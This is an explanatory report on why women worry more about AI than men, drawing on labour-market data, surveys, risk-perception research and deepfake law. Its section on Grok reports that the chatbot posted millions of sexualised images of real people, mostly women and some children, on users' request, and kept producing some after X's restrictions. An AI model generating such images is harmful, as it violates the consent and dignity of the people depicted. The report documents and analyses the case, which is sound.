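In *Men Are Experiencing More Job Growth Than Women in AI-Exposed Occupations*, written for Pew Research Center, Smith (2026) compared exposure scores, which describe what AI could do, with employment records, which show what has happened to jobs since AI spread. The scores came from O*NET, the US Labor Department's database of the tasks in each occupation, and the employment figures came from the Current Population Survey, a monthly government survey of households. Smith compared average employment in 2017–19 with the average for January 2023 to June 2026.

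The analysis covers 480 occupations with scores from 0 to 3.5, according to *Men see stronger job growth than women in AI-exposed occupations, Pew finds* (2026). Zero marks the least exposed occupation, not one that AI cannot affect at all. Construction labourers scored 0.70, home health aides 1.14, bank tellers 1.64 and accountants 3.09. Pew compared the growth of men's and women's employment within each occupation, then examined whether the gap widened with exposure. The table shows the change in employment associated with each additional point:

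| Workers | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| All | +6.3% | +0.2% |
| High school diploma or less | +8.8% | −9.5% |
| Some college, no bachelor's degree | +3.6% | −6.0% |
| Bachelor's degree or more | +0.8% | +0.7% |

The figures for people with a bachelor's degree are not statistically significant.

The effect of each point compounds. In the least exposed occupation, the model puts the change in men's employment at −4.9%. In the most exposed, 3.5 points higher, men's employment relative to 2017–19 is:

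0.951 × 1.063^3.5 ≈ 1.178

That is growth of 17.8%. Women's employment fell by 0.1% at the bottom of the scale and rose by 0.5% at the top. Women as a whole did not lose jobs in highly exposed occupations, but nearly all the growth there went to men. Men's growth overtakes women's at a score of about 0.8, the score for carpenters.

The losses among women without degrees are more worrying, because many of them work as secretaries, receptionists and customer service representatives. Men without degrees more often drive trucks, build houses or move freight, so the 8.8% gain applies to relatively few of them, as Adkins (2026) points out in *Women's jobs show greater vulnerability to AI than men's*.

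Pew does not claim that AI caused these changes, and other causes are plausible. Leaving out 2020 to 2022 removes the worst of the pandemic but not its lasting effects, such as remote work. If more men took office jobs for reasons unrelated to AI, Pew's model would show much the same pattern. Rising education levels could also explain some of the losses. When a secretary without a degree retires and a graduate replaces her, employment falls among less educated women even though the job still exists.

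Evidence from Europe gives more reason for caution. In Britain, Henseke and colleagues found that pay in occupations more exposed to AI had been falling behind since before ChatGPT's release. Job advertisements for those occupations also fell after 2022, but the link with AI exposure disappeared once the researchers accounted for how easily people could do the work from home. Research summarised by the Stanford lab found that young workers in Denmark lost ground in exposed occupations, but that the changes at individual firms were unrelated to whether the firm encouraged AI use.

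### Young women in American payroll data

If AI were driving men's and women's employment apart, the gap between them should be much wider in exposed jobs than in others. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard* tests this with records from the payroll company ADP, covering 25,000 firms that employed 4.6 million workers in November 2022. The figures are yearly changes in employment since that month among people aged 22 to 25:

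| Occupations | Women | Men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most exposed fifth | −4.5% | −2.5% | 2.0 points |
| Least exposed fifth | +1.3% | +2.7% | 1.4 points |

Young women did worse than young men even in jobs that AI hardly affects. Over the past year, the gap was wider in the least exposed fifth of occupations (4.7 points) than in the most exposed fifth (2.3 points).

Young women are also more likely to work in exposed occupations, with 43.8% of them in the most exposed fifth, compared with 32.4% of young men. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Stanford and ADP have new payroll data on Gen Z women*, writes that this difference accounts for most of the gap in employment growth, but the figures suggest otherwise. Men's employment grew 5.2 points a year more slowly in the most exposed fifth than in the least exposed. Women are 11.4 points more likely than men to work in the most exposed fifth and 3.1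 points more likely to work in the next. Even if growth in both were 5.2 points slower, the difference in occupations would account for only about:

(0.114 + 0.031) × 5.2 ≈ 0.75 points a year

That is about half the gap in the jobs AI affects least. The lab itself concludes only that the part of the gap related to AI comes mainly from the occupations women hold.

These results fit poorly with Pew's, where the gap widened clearly with exposure. Pew's analysis covers workers of all ages and starts before the pandemic, while the payroll comparison covers young workers since late 2022. The payroll sample also includes only firms with five years of records, and the lab warns that the sample does not represent the whole labour market.

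### Who could find another job

Losing a job matters less to someone who can easily find another. *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) scored occupations on four things that help people recover from a layoff: savings, age, transferable skills and living in an area with many employers. Of the 37.1 million American workers in the most exposed quarter of occupations, 26.5 million had above-average capacity to adapt, including software developers, lawyers and financial managers.

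Another 6.1 million workers had high exposure and low capacity to adapt, and about 86% of them were women. Many are office clerks, secretaries or receptionists. Mark Muro, one of the researchers, told CBS News that the risk comes from the work these women do, not from a lack of competence.

The size of this group depends on the method. Manning and Aguirre (2026) put it at 3.3 million in their book chapter, *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* The index also relies mostly on evidence from local layoffs. If AI reduced demand for clerks, receptionists and payroll staff at the same time, skills that transfer between these jobs would help little.

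### Care duties and insecure contracts

Two people with the same job title can face different risks from AI. In their report for King's College London, Seo and Chung argue that exposure scores leave out much of this difference because they are calculated as if the labour market were the same for women and men. Women hold more of the part-time, fixed-term and low-paid jobs, which employers are more likely to cut when AI can do some of the work. Women also do more unpaid care at home, which leaves them less time to retrain.

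Seo and Chung also point out that people decide which jobs to automate. Managers who see clerical work as mere support may overlook the judgement it takes and think that software can replace all of it. Meanwhile, unpaid care attracts little investment in AI. If AI threatens a woman's office job but doesn't lighten her work at home, she has less to gain from it than a man in the same office. This might help explain why, in Pew's 2026 survey, women differed from men more in optimism than in pessimism.

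Their report proposes a framework but does not test it. They also overstate one piece of evidence, writing that the ILO predicts female-dominated jobs are twice as likely to be "replaced". The ILO describes these jobs as almost twice as likely to be exposed, and expects AI to change the quality of jobs more than their number.

### Does job exposure explain the concern gap?

Exposure to AI at work differs between women and men, so it could help explain the gender gap in concern. If it does, it should also predict concern among people of the same sex, but the evidence for this is mixed. Murugan and colleagues suggest that greater exposure may explain why women are less optimistic about AI, but they do not test this. They cite interviews with 81,000 users of Claude, in which people in more exposed occupations were more likely to worry about losing their jobs. Those interviews covered only people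 who already use AI, and losing one's job is only one of the concerns people have about it.

Differences by education suggest that greater exposure to AI does not always bring greater concern. In Britain, Henseke and colleagues found that high-skill occupations ranked 37 percentile points above lower-skilled ones in exposure. Yet in Pew's 2025 survey, Americans with postgraduate degrees were less likely to be mainly concerned about AI than those with a high school education or less. People may care less about whether AI can do their work than about what would happen to them if it did. If so, their capacity to adapt should predict concern better than their exposure does.

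Even a strong link between exposure and concern would explain little of the gap, because most women do not work in the most exposed jobs. Suppose that holding one of them makes a person 20 points more likely to be mainly concerned about AI. With the ILO's shares for high-income countries, exposure would account for:

(0.096 − 0.035) × 20 ≈ 1.2 points

The concern gap in Pew's 2025 survey was 10 points. The result is similar for the 6.1 million Americans with high exposure and low capacity to adapt, who make up about 7% of working women and 1% of working men if women are half the workforce. The wider category of young people in the most exposed fifth of occupations gives a contribution of 2.3 points. The contribution would be even smaller among all adults, because many have no job. But these calculations ignore differences in exposure among other workers, and people who worry about a partner's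 or child's job.

A direct test would compare how concerned women and men in the same occupation are about AI. In the lottery study, which came close, women saw more risk than men both in jobs that AI could automate and in jobs it was likely to complement. A European study, *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026), compared people within the same broad occupational groups, but it measured their use of AI rather than their concern about it. Men were still 4.4 points more likely than women to use generative AI after the researchers accounted for occupation, computer use and job content. Something other than the type of work must therefore affect how women and men respond to AI, and it could include the insecure contracts and care duties that Seo and Chung describe.

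In Pew's employment analysis, exposure to AI made no significant difference to job growth among graduates of either sex, yet the lottery study found a gender gap in perceived risk among graduates too. If fear for their own jobs were the main reason for women's concern, the gap should also be wider in forecasts of AI's effect on people's own lives than in forecasts of its effect on society, but in Pew's 2026 survey the two gaps were the same size.

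Exposure to generative AI cannot have created the gender gap, because Pew had already found one in 2021, before the release of ChatGPT. Earlier waves of automation had mainly affected lower-skilled work, and few people at the time would have expected software to write a secretary's letters. But exposure may now add to the worries of women in clerical jobs.

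## Sexual deepfakes: the Grok images and the laws against them

Women's jobs are only somewhat more exposed to AI than men's, but sexual deepfakes harm women much more than men. If women judge AI partly by how people have used it against women, this harm could widen the gender gap in concern. The best-documented case began on the social media platform X in the last days of 2025.

### The images made with Grok

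Elon Musk's AI company xAI makes the chatbot Grok and owned X at the time. Grok has a public account on X, and xAI added image editing to it in December 2025. Users could then ask Grok to undress a real person in a photo or put them in a sexual pose, and it would post the result publicly in the same thread. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) point out in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* that sexual deepfakes used to require a specialised tool and a separate place to publish the result. On X, users could create and publish one with a single request.

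Requests surged after 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation, that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days to 8 January, up from about 312,000 in the previous nine days. One woman who found a sexualised image of herself demanded that Grok delete it and wrote, "I didn't give you my permission".

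The Times, the European non-profit AI Forensics and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), which researches online abuse, each estimated how many of the images were sexual. AI Forensics published its results in *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026).

| Who counted | Images examined | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The New York Times | 525,000 | Sexual images of women | At least 41% |
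| CCDH | 20,000 | Sexual poses, underwear, swimwear and similar, for anyone | 65% |
| AI Forensics | More than 20,000 | People in minimal clothing | 53% |

The Times used one AI model to find images of women and another to judge whether they were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. Its share implies about 1.8 million sexualised images of women. CCDH found 12,995 sexualised images in its random sample and scaled up to the 4.6 million that it believed Grok had made over 11 days, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*:

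(12,995 / 20,000) × 4.6 million ≈ 3.0 million

With a sample this large, sampling error could shift the 65% by less than a point. The two totals differ mainly because CCDH included images of men and children. The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* reports that CCDH put the number showing women at almost two million, close to the Times figure.

These are counts of images, not victims, since one person can appear in many images. Neither team could establish whether the people shown had consented. Musk evidently approved of his own bikini picture, and some other users will have edited photos of themselves.

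The estimate for children is less precise. CCDH found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample, which scales up to about 23,000, or between roughly 19,000 and 28,000 allowing for sampling error. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, treats this central estimate as a minimum, writing that users generated "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material. CCDH's definition also included swimwear, so some of the images may not meet the legal definition of abuse material.

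Most of the people depicted were women. AI Forensics found that 81% of those shown in minimal clothing presented as women. Some were actresses, musicians or influencers, and others appeared to be ordinary X users.

### What X changed

On 8 January, X limited Grok's image tools on the platform to paying users, and the number of images fell sharply. The following week, X said Grok's account would no longer produce images of real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then refused most requests for bikini images but still made some other revealing images, and that the new limits did not cover Grok's own app and website.

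To study what happened next, Fontana and colleagues collected two million public conversations with Grok between 19 February and 27 March. About 50,000 of these included an image made by Grok that the researchers could still retrieve. An AI model flagged 2,643 of those as containing sexual deepfakes made on request, and a human reviewer confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the roughly 50,000. Excluding 57 cases in which users said they were the person pictured, the share was 2.94%.

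The 3% figure is not comparable with the January figures of 41% and 65%, so it does not show that the problem shrank. The January counts included every sexualised image, whereas Fontana and colleagues counted only conversations in which a user explicitly asked for a sexualised image of a real person and got one. They have no comparable data from before the restrictions. They did find that the abuse continued after the restrictions, and that about 81% of the targets presented as women.

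Of the 839 users who obtained such images, 170 did so more than once, and they were responsible for 56% of the cases. Nine users were responsible for a fifth of all cases. X could therefore have prevented many of them by suspending repeat offenders, although some would have opened new accounts.

In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that found sexualised deepfakes still on Grok's platform. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites a Reuters investigation in which Grok sexualised pictures of people even when the user said the people pictured had not consented.

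### Counting images and counting victims

Before Grok, researchers mostly studied specialised websites. One of the largest, MrDeepFakes, hosted 43,000 sexual deepfake videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. In 2025, Gibson and colleagues examined 20 popular "nudification" sites and found that many were intended for pictures of women, according to the literature review by Fontana and colleagues.

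Surveys of the public show a smaller gender difference. Stevens, Enock and colleagues (2024), in *Women are less comfortable expressing opinions online than men*, asked 1,992 British adults about image-based sexual abuse, which includes sharing real intimate pictures without consent. In the past year, 8.4% of women and 8.5% of men had seen it online. Women were slightly more likely than men to report being targeted directly, but the difference was not statistically significant. Other surveys they cite found that men were more often victims of "sextortion", in which a blackmailer threatens to release intimate images.

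Counts of online material and surveys of victims measure different things. A famous woman who appears in hundreds of videos adds hundreds to a count of online material, but a survey would count her at most once. Surveys also miss victims who never learn that a deepfake of them exists. And since image-based abuse includes more than deepfakes, men could report as much of it as women do even if most deepfakes show women. So it is reasonable to say that most known sexual deepfakes depict women, but not that nearly all victims of image-based abuse are women.

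### The law in the United States, Britain and the European Union

Laws against sexual deepfakes can target the people who make or share them, the platforms that host them, or the companies that supply the tools. The main measures are:

| Law | Whom it binds | What it requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Take It Down Act | Individuals | Not to publish intimate images without consent | May 2025 |
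| US Take It Down Act | Platforms | To remove them within 48 hours of a valid request | May 2026 |
| UK Online Safety Act | Platforms | To assess the risk, limit it and remove illegal images swiftly | March 2025 |
| UK sexual offences law | Individuals | Not to create or request sexual deepfakes of adults without consent | February 2026 |
| EU Digital Services Act | Very large platforms | To assess and reduce risks from their services | August 2023 |
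| EU AI Act | Suppliers and users of AI | Not to supply or use AI for sexual deepfakes without explicit consent | December 2026 |

The Take It Down Act covers real images and AI-made ones that a reasonable viewer could not tell from real ones. Publishing an image carries up to two years in prison if it shows an adult and up to three if it shows a child. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, enforces the removal duty. Congress gave platforms a year to prepare, so the duty did not yet apply when Grok's images spread in January.

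A legal deadline addresses platforms' failure to remove images that victims report. When Qiwei and colleagues tested X's reporting system in a 2024 study, X quickly removed the images they reported for breach of copyright, but after three weeks it had removed none of those they reported as non-consensual nudity. Still, the 48 hours begin only when a victim finds an image and reports it. At January's average rate of 200,000 sexualised images of women a day, Grok would post another 400,000 in those 48 hours.

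The laws also differ in how they define an intimate image. The American law broadly requires nudity or sexual conduct, so many of the bikini pictures probably fall outside it. The EU's ban is similarly limited to realistic material showing a person's "intimate parts" or "sexually explicit activities", according to Jarovsky (2026) in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. British law also covers people in underwear, so it applies to more of the images users asked Grok to make.

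The EU ban on nudification apps took effect on 2 December (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). It also covers general AI systems, which companies may not sell in the EU without adequate safeguards against such images (Kitson, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, 2026). Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ban could prevent images that a removal duty would only take down later.

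Vergnolle, a legal scholar, questions whether Europe needed a new ban when it had not enforced its existing rules. The Digital Services Act required X to assess the risks of its service, yet X did not assess Grok in any of its three annual reports. In one report, it rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". Vergnolle's argument is strong for X but weaker for small nudification apps, because the duty to assess such risks applies only to very large services.

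There is little evidence on whether these laws work. Fontana and colleagues cite a study by Cuevas and Ribeiro that found new regulation in the United States did not suppress activity on three forums where people made sexual deepfakes. But that study appeared in early 2026, before the removal duty applied, and the EU ban is only days old. In September, Ofcom (2026), Britain's online safety regulator, was still warning companies that they had weeks left to put in place measures against intimate images and deepfakes.

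### Does fear of online abuse explain the concern gap?

Harassment could explain part of the gap if women fear it more than men do and if people who fear it are warier of AI. There is good evidence that women fear it more. *Understanding gender differences in experiences and concerns surrounding online harms* (Enock, Stevens and colleagues, 2024) reported early results from the same British survey, which asked about 15 online harms in June 2023. Women and men had seen such harms about equally often overall, but women were more afraid of every one. Half of the women and 30% of the men feared becoming targets of image-based sexual abuse.

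Enock and colleagues describe women as 136% "more fearful", a figure that compares odds. The share of women who were afraid was about 1.7 times the share of men.

Women's fear is not excessive just because their exposure was similar to men's. The survey counted people as exposed even if they had only seen a harm aimed at someone else. In their fuller analysis, Stevens and colleagues found that women were more often direct targets of misogyny, cyberstalking and unwanted sexual images, and men of hate speech, trolling and physical threats. Women were also more likely to say that something online had left them sad, angry or physically unwell.

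Much of the fear comes from other people's experiences. When asked where their fears came from, 65% of women and 60% of men named the media, while only 30% of women and 29% of men named something that had happened to them. A widely reported case like Grok's could therefore frighten many women who were never targeted.

Women also take more precautions. In the British survey, 89% of women and 81% of men had made a social media account private. Fear had made 54% of women and 40% of men less likely to share photos, though 23% of each said they were comfortable posting pictures of themselves. The largest differences were about speech. Only 23% of women felt comfortable expressing political opinions online, compared with 40% of men. People who feared abuse were less comfortable taking part online than others of the same gender and similar age and internet use. The survey cannot prove that fear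 keeps women quiet, but a policymaker who judged public opinion by social media would probably hear too little from women.

The link between this fear and views of AI in general is unproven, because neither paper included questions about AI. A woman who fears sexual deepfakes may think worse of AI as a whole, or she may blame X or the men who make the deepfakes and still welcome AI in medicine.

A rough calculation shows how much the fear could matter. Suppose that people who fear image-based abuse are 20 points more likely to be mainly concerned about AI. The 20-point difference in fear between women and men would then account for:

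0.20 × 20 = 4 points

Britain's gender gap in concern was 15 points in 2025, so fear would contribute more to it than familiarity, use or job exposure appears to contribute in the American data. However, the effect of fear in this calculation is a guess. Women were more afraid of all 15 harms, so even a real correlation might reflect a general tendency to worry about life online. Direct experience could explain much less of the gap. If women were two points more likely than men to have been victims, the same effect would account for only 0.4 points.

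Other evidence suggests that sexual deepfakes are not the main cause of the gap. Pew found a gender gap in 2021, long before users of a major platform could ask its chatbot to undress strangers in photos. In the Maryland poll, women and men were almost equally concerned about identity theft or impersonation, though many respondents probably had financial fraud in mind. Concern among American adults rose by only 2 points in the year to June 2026, which included the Grok case. If the case had raised women's concern by 10 points and left men's unchanged, overall concern should have risen by about 5 points.

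### Who acted, and how quickly

| Date in 2026 | Who acted | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 8 January | X | Limited Grok's image tools on X to paying users |
| 12 January | Ofcom | Opened an investigation into X |
| 14 January | X | Announced a block on revealing images of real people |
| 26 January | European Commission | Opened an investigation into X |
| 2 December | European Union | Began to apply its ban under the AI Act |

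X made the first effective change, eight days after Musk's post. It controlled the tool and could restrict it overnight, but acted only after victims and governments had protested. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and authorities in India, France and other countries began inquiries. Ofcom (2026) called X's measures "a welcome development" but continued its investigation.

Regulators opened cases quickly but have been slow to finish them. By 14 October, nine months into its investigation of X, Ofcom had issued no provisional findings against the company, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). It had persuaded X to close gaps in its age checks for pornography and had narrowed the case to illegal content. If Ofcom finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of the company's worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The European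 Commission's case, announced in *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), was also still pending in early December.

Fair procedure accounts for some of this delay, since a company has a right to see the evidence and respond. But the delay also lets a platform profit from a harmful feature for a long time before it faces any penalty. In the United States, plaintiffs have sued xAI, alleging that it failed to build standard safeguards into Grok.

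Outsiders supplied most of the public evidence on the scale of the abuse. The Times got its data from an analytics company, and CCDH drew its own sample. In late 2025, Fontana's team asked X for data under a European rule that gives researchers access. X refused, so the team collected public posts in a way that probably broke the platform's terms. Musk sued CCDH in 2023 over its collection of data from X. A court dismissed the case, and an appeal was pending in January.

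Lawmakers had known for years that people were making sexual deepfakes of women. MrDeepFakes was at its most popular in 2023, but the EU didn't ban tools for making them until three years later, after the abuse had spread to a major platform where the public could see it. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, led work on the ban, according to Irish Legal News' *EU ban on AI ‘nudifier’ apps takes effect after McNamara-led push*. His work is an example of substantive representation by a man, since the ban mainly protects women and girls.

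## Nuclear power and the environment: an older gap and what explained it

American women rated nuclear power, pesticides and many other hazards as riskier than men did long before chatbots existed. Deepfakes and office automation cannot have caused that older gap, so part of the gap over AI may have little to do with AI itself. Researchers who studied the older hazards found that the gap depended heavily on race and politics. Their explanations led to a dispute about how much weight governments should give to public fears.

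### The 1992–93 survey of 25 hazards

For *Gender, Race, and Perception of Environmental Health Risks* (1994), Flynn, Slovic and Mertz surveyed 1,512 Americans by telephone between November 1992 and January 1993. Respondents rated the health risk to the American public from each of 25 hazards on a scale from 1 (almost none) to 4 (high). The hazards included technologies such as nuclear power plants, environmental conditions such as ozone depletion, and habits such as smoking.

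For each of the 25 hazards, women were more likely than men to choose "high risk". Averaged over all 25, the standardized difference (d) was about 0.6. That is roughly three times the typical gap over AI, although gaps based on 25 questions tend to look larger than gaps based on one.

Risk perception also differed by race. Only 23% of white men called nuclear power plants a high risk. The published percentages imply that about 37% of white women and 45% of nonwhite men did. Nonwhite women and men differed significantly on just one hazard, stress. The researchers called this pattern the white male effect.

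Flynn and colleagues argued that biology could not explain the gap, since a biological cause should also produce a gap between nonwhite men and women. They suggested that white men see less risk because they "create, manage, control, and benefit from so much of it". However, the survey included only 97 nonwhite men and 117 nonwhite women, so it could have missed a gap between them of up to about a quarter of a standard deviation, which is as large as the typical gender gap in AI risk perception.

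### The white men who saw little risk

The researchers then looked for the white men most responsible for the effect. They started with the white man who gave the lowest ratings and kept setting aside the next lowest until the remaining white men had the same average as everyone else. They set aside 246 of the 616 white men, or 40%, though later papers usually give the figure as 30% or a third. The table compares these 246 men with all other respondents, including the other white men.

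| Share who | Low-rating white men | All others |
|---|---|---|
| Trust government and industry to manage risks from technology | 48% | 31% |
| Trust the experts who build, run and regulate nuclear plants | 63% | 40% |
| Oppose letting residents close a badly run nuclear plant | 50% | 25% |
| Think the country has gone too far in pushing equal rights | 43% | 31% |
| Are politically conservative | 48% | 33% |
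| Have a college degree | 43% | 26% |

These men had more education, trusted authority more, and were less willing to let the public decide about risks. But about half of them did not say they trusted government and industry.

The procedure would find such a subgroup in any population with a lower average, so it does not show that these men were a distinct type. White men's average was about 0.7 standard deviations below everyone else's. If their ratings followed a bell curve, removing the lowest 44% would close that gap. The actual figure was 40%, close to what we would expect if white men in general rated risks somewhat lower. About 14% of everyone else, or 124 people, also scored below the cut-off. Comparing the low-scoring white men with them would have shown whether the attitudes in the table are specific to white men who see little risk or shared by anyone who does.

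Income, education, politics, age and several other traits explained almost none of the effect. When Flynn and colleagues controlled for them, the standardized coefficient for being a white man fell only from 0.33 to 0.31. They did not control for trust in institutions, so their analysis did not test the explanation they favoured.

*Gender, race, and perceived risk* (Finucane, Slovic and colleagues, 2000) used a second national survey and again found that white men differed from other groups in their risk ratings, trust and worldviews, but concluded that the difference was "more complex than originally thought". For some hazards, Asian men's ratings resembled white men's. *Gender, race, and perceived environmental risk* also found a white male effect in "Cancer Alley", a heavily polluted stretch of the Mississippi in Louisiana, where the danger was obvious.

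### Worldview and identity

In *Culture and Identity-Protective Cognition* (2007), the legal scholar Dan Kahan and several colleagues, including Braman and Slovic, proposed that people judge dangers in ways that protect the standing of groups they belong to, which they called identity-protective cognition. A man whose standing depends on industry, for example, has a motive to doubt that industry is poisoning the air, because accepting the claim would justify restrictions on work that he and his peers respect.

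Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2005), in *Gender, Race, and Risk Perception*, an earlier working paper on the same study, report a telephone survey of 1,844 American adults in 2004. Two sets of 16 statements measured worldviews. One ran from egalitarian to hierarchical, the view that people's roles and rewards should depend on their social position. The other ran from communitarian to individualist. Respondents also rated the risks of nuclear power, global warming and pollution, which the researchers averaged into a single score:

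| Worldview | White women | White men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical individualist | 2.90 | 2.61 | 0.29 |
| Hierarchical communitarian | 3.07 | 2.80 | 0.27 |
| Egalitarian individualist | 3.28 | 3.10 | 0.18 |
| Egalitarian communitarian | 3.35 | 3.23 | 0.12 |
| **All** | **3.13** | **2.83** | **0.30** |

Both women and men worried less about the environment the more hierarchical their worldview was, but the decline was steeper among men. The theory predicts this difference because, in a hierarchical worldview, running industry and government is mainly men's work, so criticism of industry threatens men's status more than women's.

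Worldviews also differed between the sexes. Among white respondents, 49% of men and 31% of women were hierarchical individualists. But if white men had held the four worldviews in the same proportions as white women, their average would have been about 2.92, which closes only 0.09 of the 0.30-point gap. Most of the gap is between women and men who share a worldview.

Kahan and colleagues went further and attributed the entire gap to hierarchical white men. When they modeled those men separately, the risk ratings of the remaining men and women did not differ significantly. But the comparison is uneven because it removes hierarchical white men and keeps hierarchical women, who worry less than other women. Among white egalitarians, women still gave higher risk ratings than men.

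The theory's best evidence comes from risks that reverse the usual pattern. Hierarchical people were the least worried about pollution and guns but the most worried that abortion endangers women's health. Among white respondents, hierarchical women worried about this more than hierarchical men did. The researchers had predicted this difference because abortion rights seem to devalue motherhood, the source of these women's status. A later survey of 800 people by Kahan's research group (Cultural Cognition Project, 2012) found that white men worried more than others that high business taxes would harm society. A general dislike of risk among women cannot explain these results.

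*Bringing Ideology In* (McCright and Dunlap, 2012) found a similar pattern in nine Gallup surveys from 2001 to 2010. Conservative white men worried less about the environment than other Americans, even with the separate effects of ideology, race and gender controlled for. The paper suggests that a wish to defend the existing social order contributes to this difference, along with identity protection.

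### Knowledge, health and safety

Two older explanations concern women rather than white men. The first is that women worry more because they know less about science, but the gap persists among people with the same education. Women in the physical sciences have rated nuclear risks higher than their male colleagues did. Women also saw more danger than men in alcohol and AIDS, where engineering knowledge is of little use.

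The second explanation is that women give more weight to health and safety, perhaps because they do more of the caregiving. Davidson and Freudenburg favoured it in their 1996 review of research on gender and environmental concern. Kahan and colleagues object that Black men rated risks about as high as women did, even though nobody supposes that Black men are raised to be more caring than white men.

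Two groups can worry equally for different reasons, which weakens that objection. In the 1992–93 survey, 45% of white respondents and about 66% of nonwhite respondents said there were serious environmental health problems where they lived. Nonwhite Americans were more exposed to many toxic substances, so their higher ratings may partly reflect more pollution, while white women's may reflect greater concern for health.

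The four explanations make different predictions about AI:

| Explanation | What it predicts for AI |
|---|---|
| Social position and trust | Groups with less power worry more, and the gender gap shrinks among people with equal trust in those who run AI |
| Identity protection | The gap is widest among people who see the technology industry as part of their own standing |
| Health and safety | The gap is widest for AI that could injure people or make them ill |
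| Lack of knowledge | The gap disappears among people who understand AI equally well |

The health and safety explanation has mixed support. In Pew's 2021 survey, the gender gap was wider for driverless cars, which can kill people, than for AI in general. In Maryland, however, women and men differed most over jobs and education, which are not mainly matters of physical safety. The knowledge explanation has less support, since familiarity with AI accounted for only about 1 point of the 18-point gap in Pew's 2026 survey.

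### Race, politics and trust in studies of AI

The gender gap in the white male effect still appears in attitudes to AI, but the racial gap mostly does not. In Pew's 2026 survey, white adults were the racial group most pessimistic about AI's effect on society. *From tools to thieves* (2025), a study of the metaphors people use for AI, found that nonwhite participants, particularly Black participants, trusted AI more than white participants did and were more willing to adopt it. It also found that men saw AI as warmer and more competent than women did. According to the literature review in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025), race has been an inconsistent predictor of attitudes to AI. The review cites a study in which Black and white respondents trusted predictive policing equally.

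These results don't fit well with the theory that people with less power see more danger in every technology, though results for other groups fit it better. The University of Michigan's *Marginalized Americans are highly skeptical of artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that women, gender minorities and disabled people view AI more negatively than their majority-group peers. Perhaps a group's view of a technology depends on whether its members expect that technology to treat them badly. A more direct test of the white male effect would compare the gender gap among white Americans with the gap among Black, Hispanic and Asian Americans.

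Political views are also related differently to perceived risk from AI. Conservatives usually see less risk in environmental hazards, but Castelo and Ward (2021), in *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence*, found that socially conservative people saw more risk in medical AI and driverless cars. They asked 400 online workers to rate the risk of relying on AI from 0 to 100. Women's ratings were still 7 to 11 points higher than those of men with the same conservatism, age, education and income. If the men in a population are more conservative than the women, that difference would narrow the gender gap in these ratings.

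Participants had first read that AI might destroy jobs or turn against humans, which may have alarmed some more than others. By February 2026, Republicans had become less pessimistic about AI than Democrats, while women remained more pessimistic than men. Identity protection could still play a role, because the theory concerns what a technology means to a group, and AI can represent both the success of American business and a threat to traditional work. But that flexibility makes the theory hard to refute unless researchers say in advance which groups AI will threaten.

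*Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) tests whether a subgroup of men accounts for the gender gap in AI risk perception. Using 2024 data, the study grouped people into classes by their pattern of answers. Men were about twice as likely as women to be in the least concerned class, which also had the most trust in AI. The study concludes that gender mainly affects who ends up in this class, rather than lowering concern evenly among men.

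This could be right, but a small subgroup can be enough to explain a small overall gap. If d is 0.2 and answers follow a bell curve, excluding the least worried tenth of men would bring the average for the remaining men level with that for women. The study also found that demographic traits in general were weak predictors of which class a person belonged to.

How trust predicts opinions about AI policy depends on whom people trust. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) found that trust in government and trust in industry were correlated (r = 0.50) but predicted support for restricting AI in opposite directions. Flynn and colleagues had combined government and industry in a single question. A woman who distrusts AI companies may want regulators to have more power, while one who distrusts the government may not, even if both are equally worried about AI.

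### Sunstein against Slovic and Kahan

If worry about a technology depends on a person's worldview, officials may be unsure whether to respect that worry as an opinion or correct it as a mistake. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued for correcting it in *Laws of Fear*. As Kahan recounts in the Cultural Cognition Project's *Is cultural cognition an instance of “bounded rationality”?*, Sunstein attributed public conflict over risk to quick, intuitive thinking. For example, people overestimate how likely a vivid disaster is because it is easy to remember. Sunstein wanted to give more power to expert agencies insulated from politics, which can weigh the evidence slowly and spend money where it saves the most lives.

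Kahan, Slovic and two colleagues replied in 2006 that a general weakness in human reasoning cannot explain many of these conflicts, because they set one part of the public against another. They argued that people's ratings of risk express values, such as views on how much power to give industry, and that experts have no special authority on values.

Sunstein answered that people's values deserve respect, but that it is "hardly undemocratic" for officials to ignore their factual errors. On this view, a belief that nuclear plants often explode is wrong whether it comes from a vivid memory or from a dislike of big companies. Kahan and Slovic (2006) responded in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk* that a real commitment to democracy rules out simply dismissing beliefs that grow out of a worldview.

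Kahan's group spent the next decade testing whether careless thinking causes the divisions. They found that the people most disposed to careful reasoning were the most divided on climate change, fracking and concealed handguns, though they should have agreed more if carelessness were the cause. They were more divided because they used their skill to defend their group's position.

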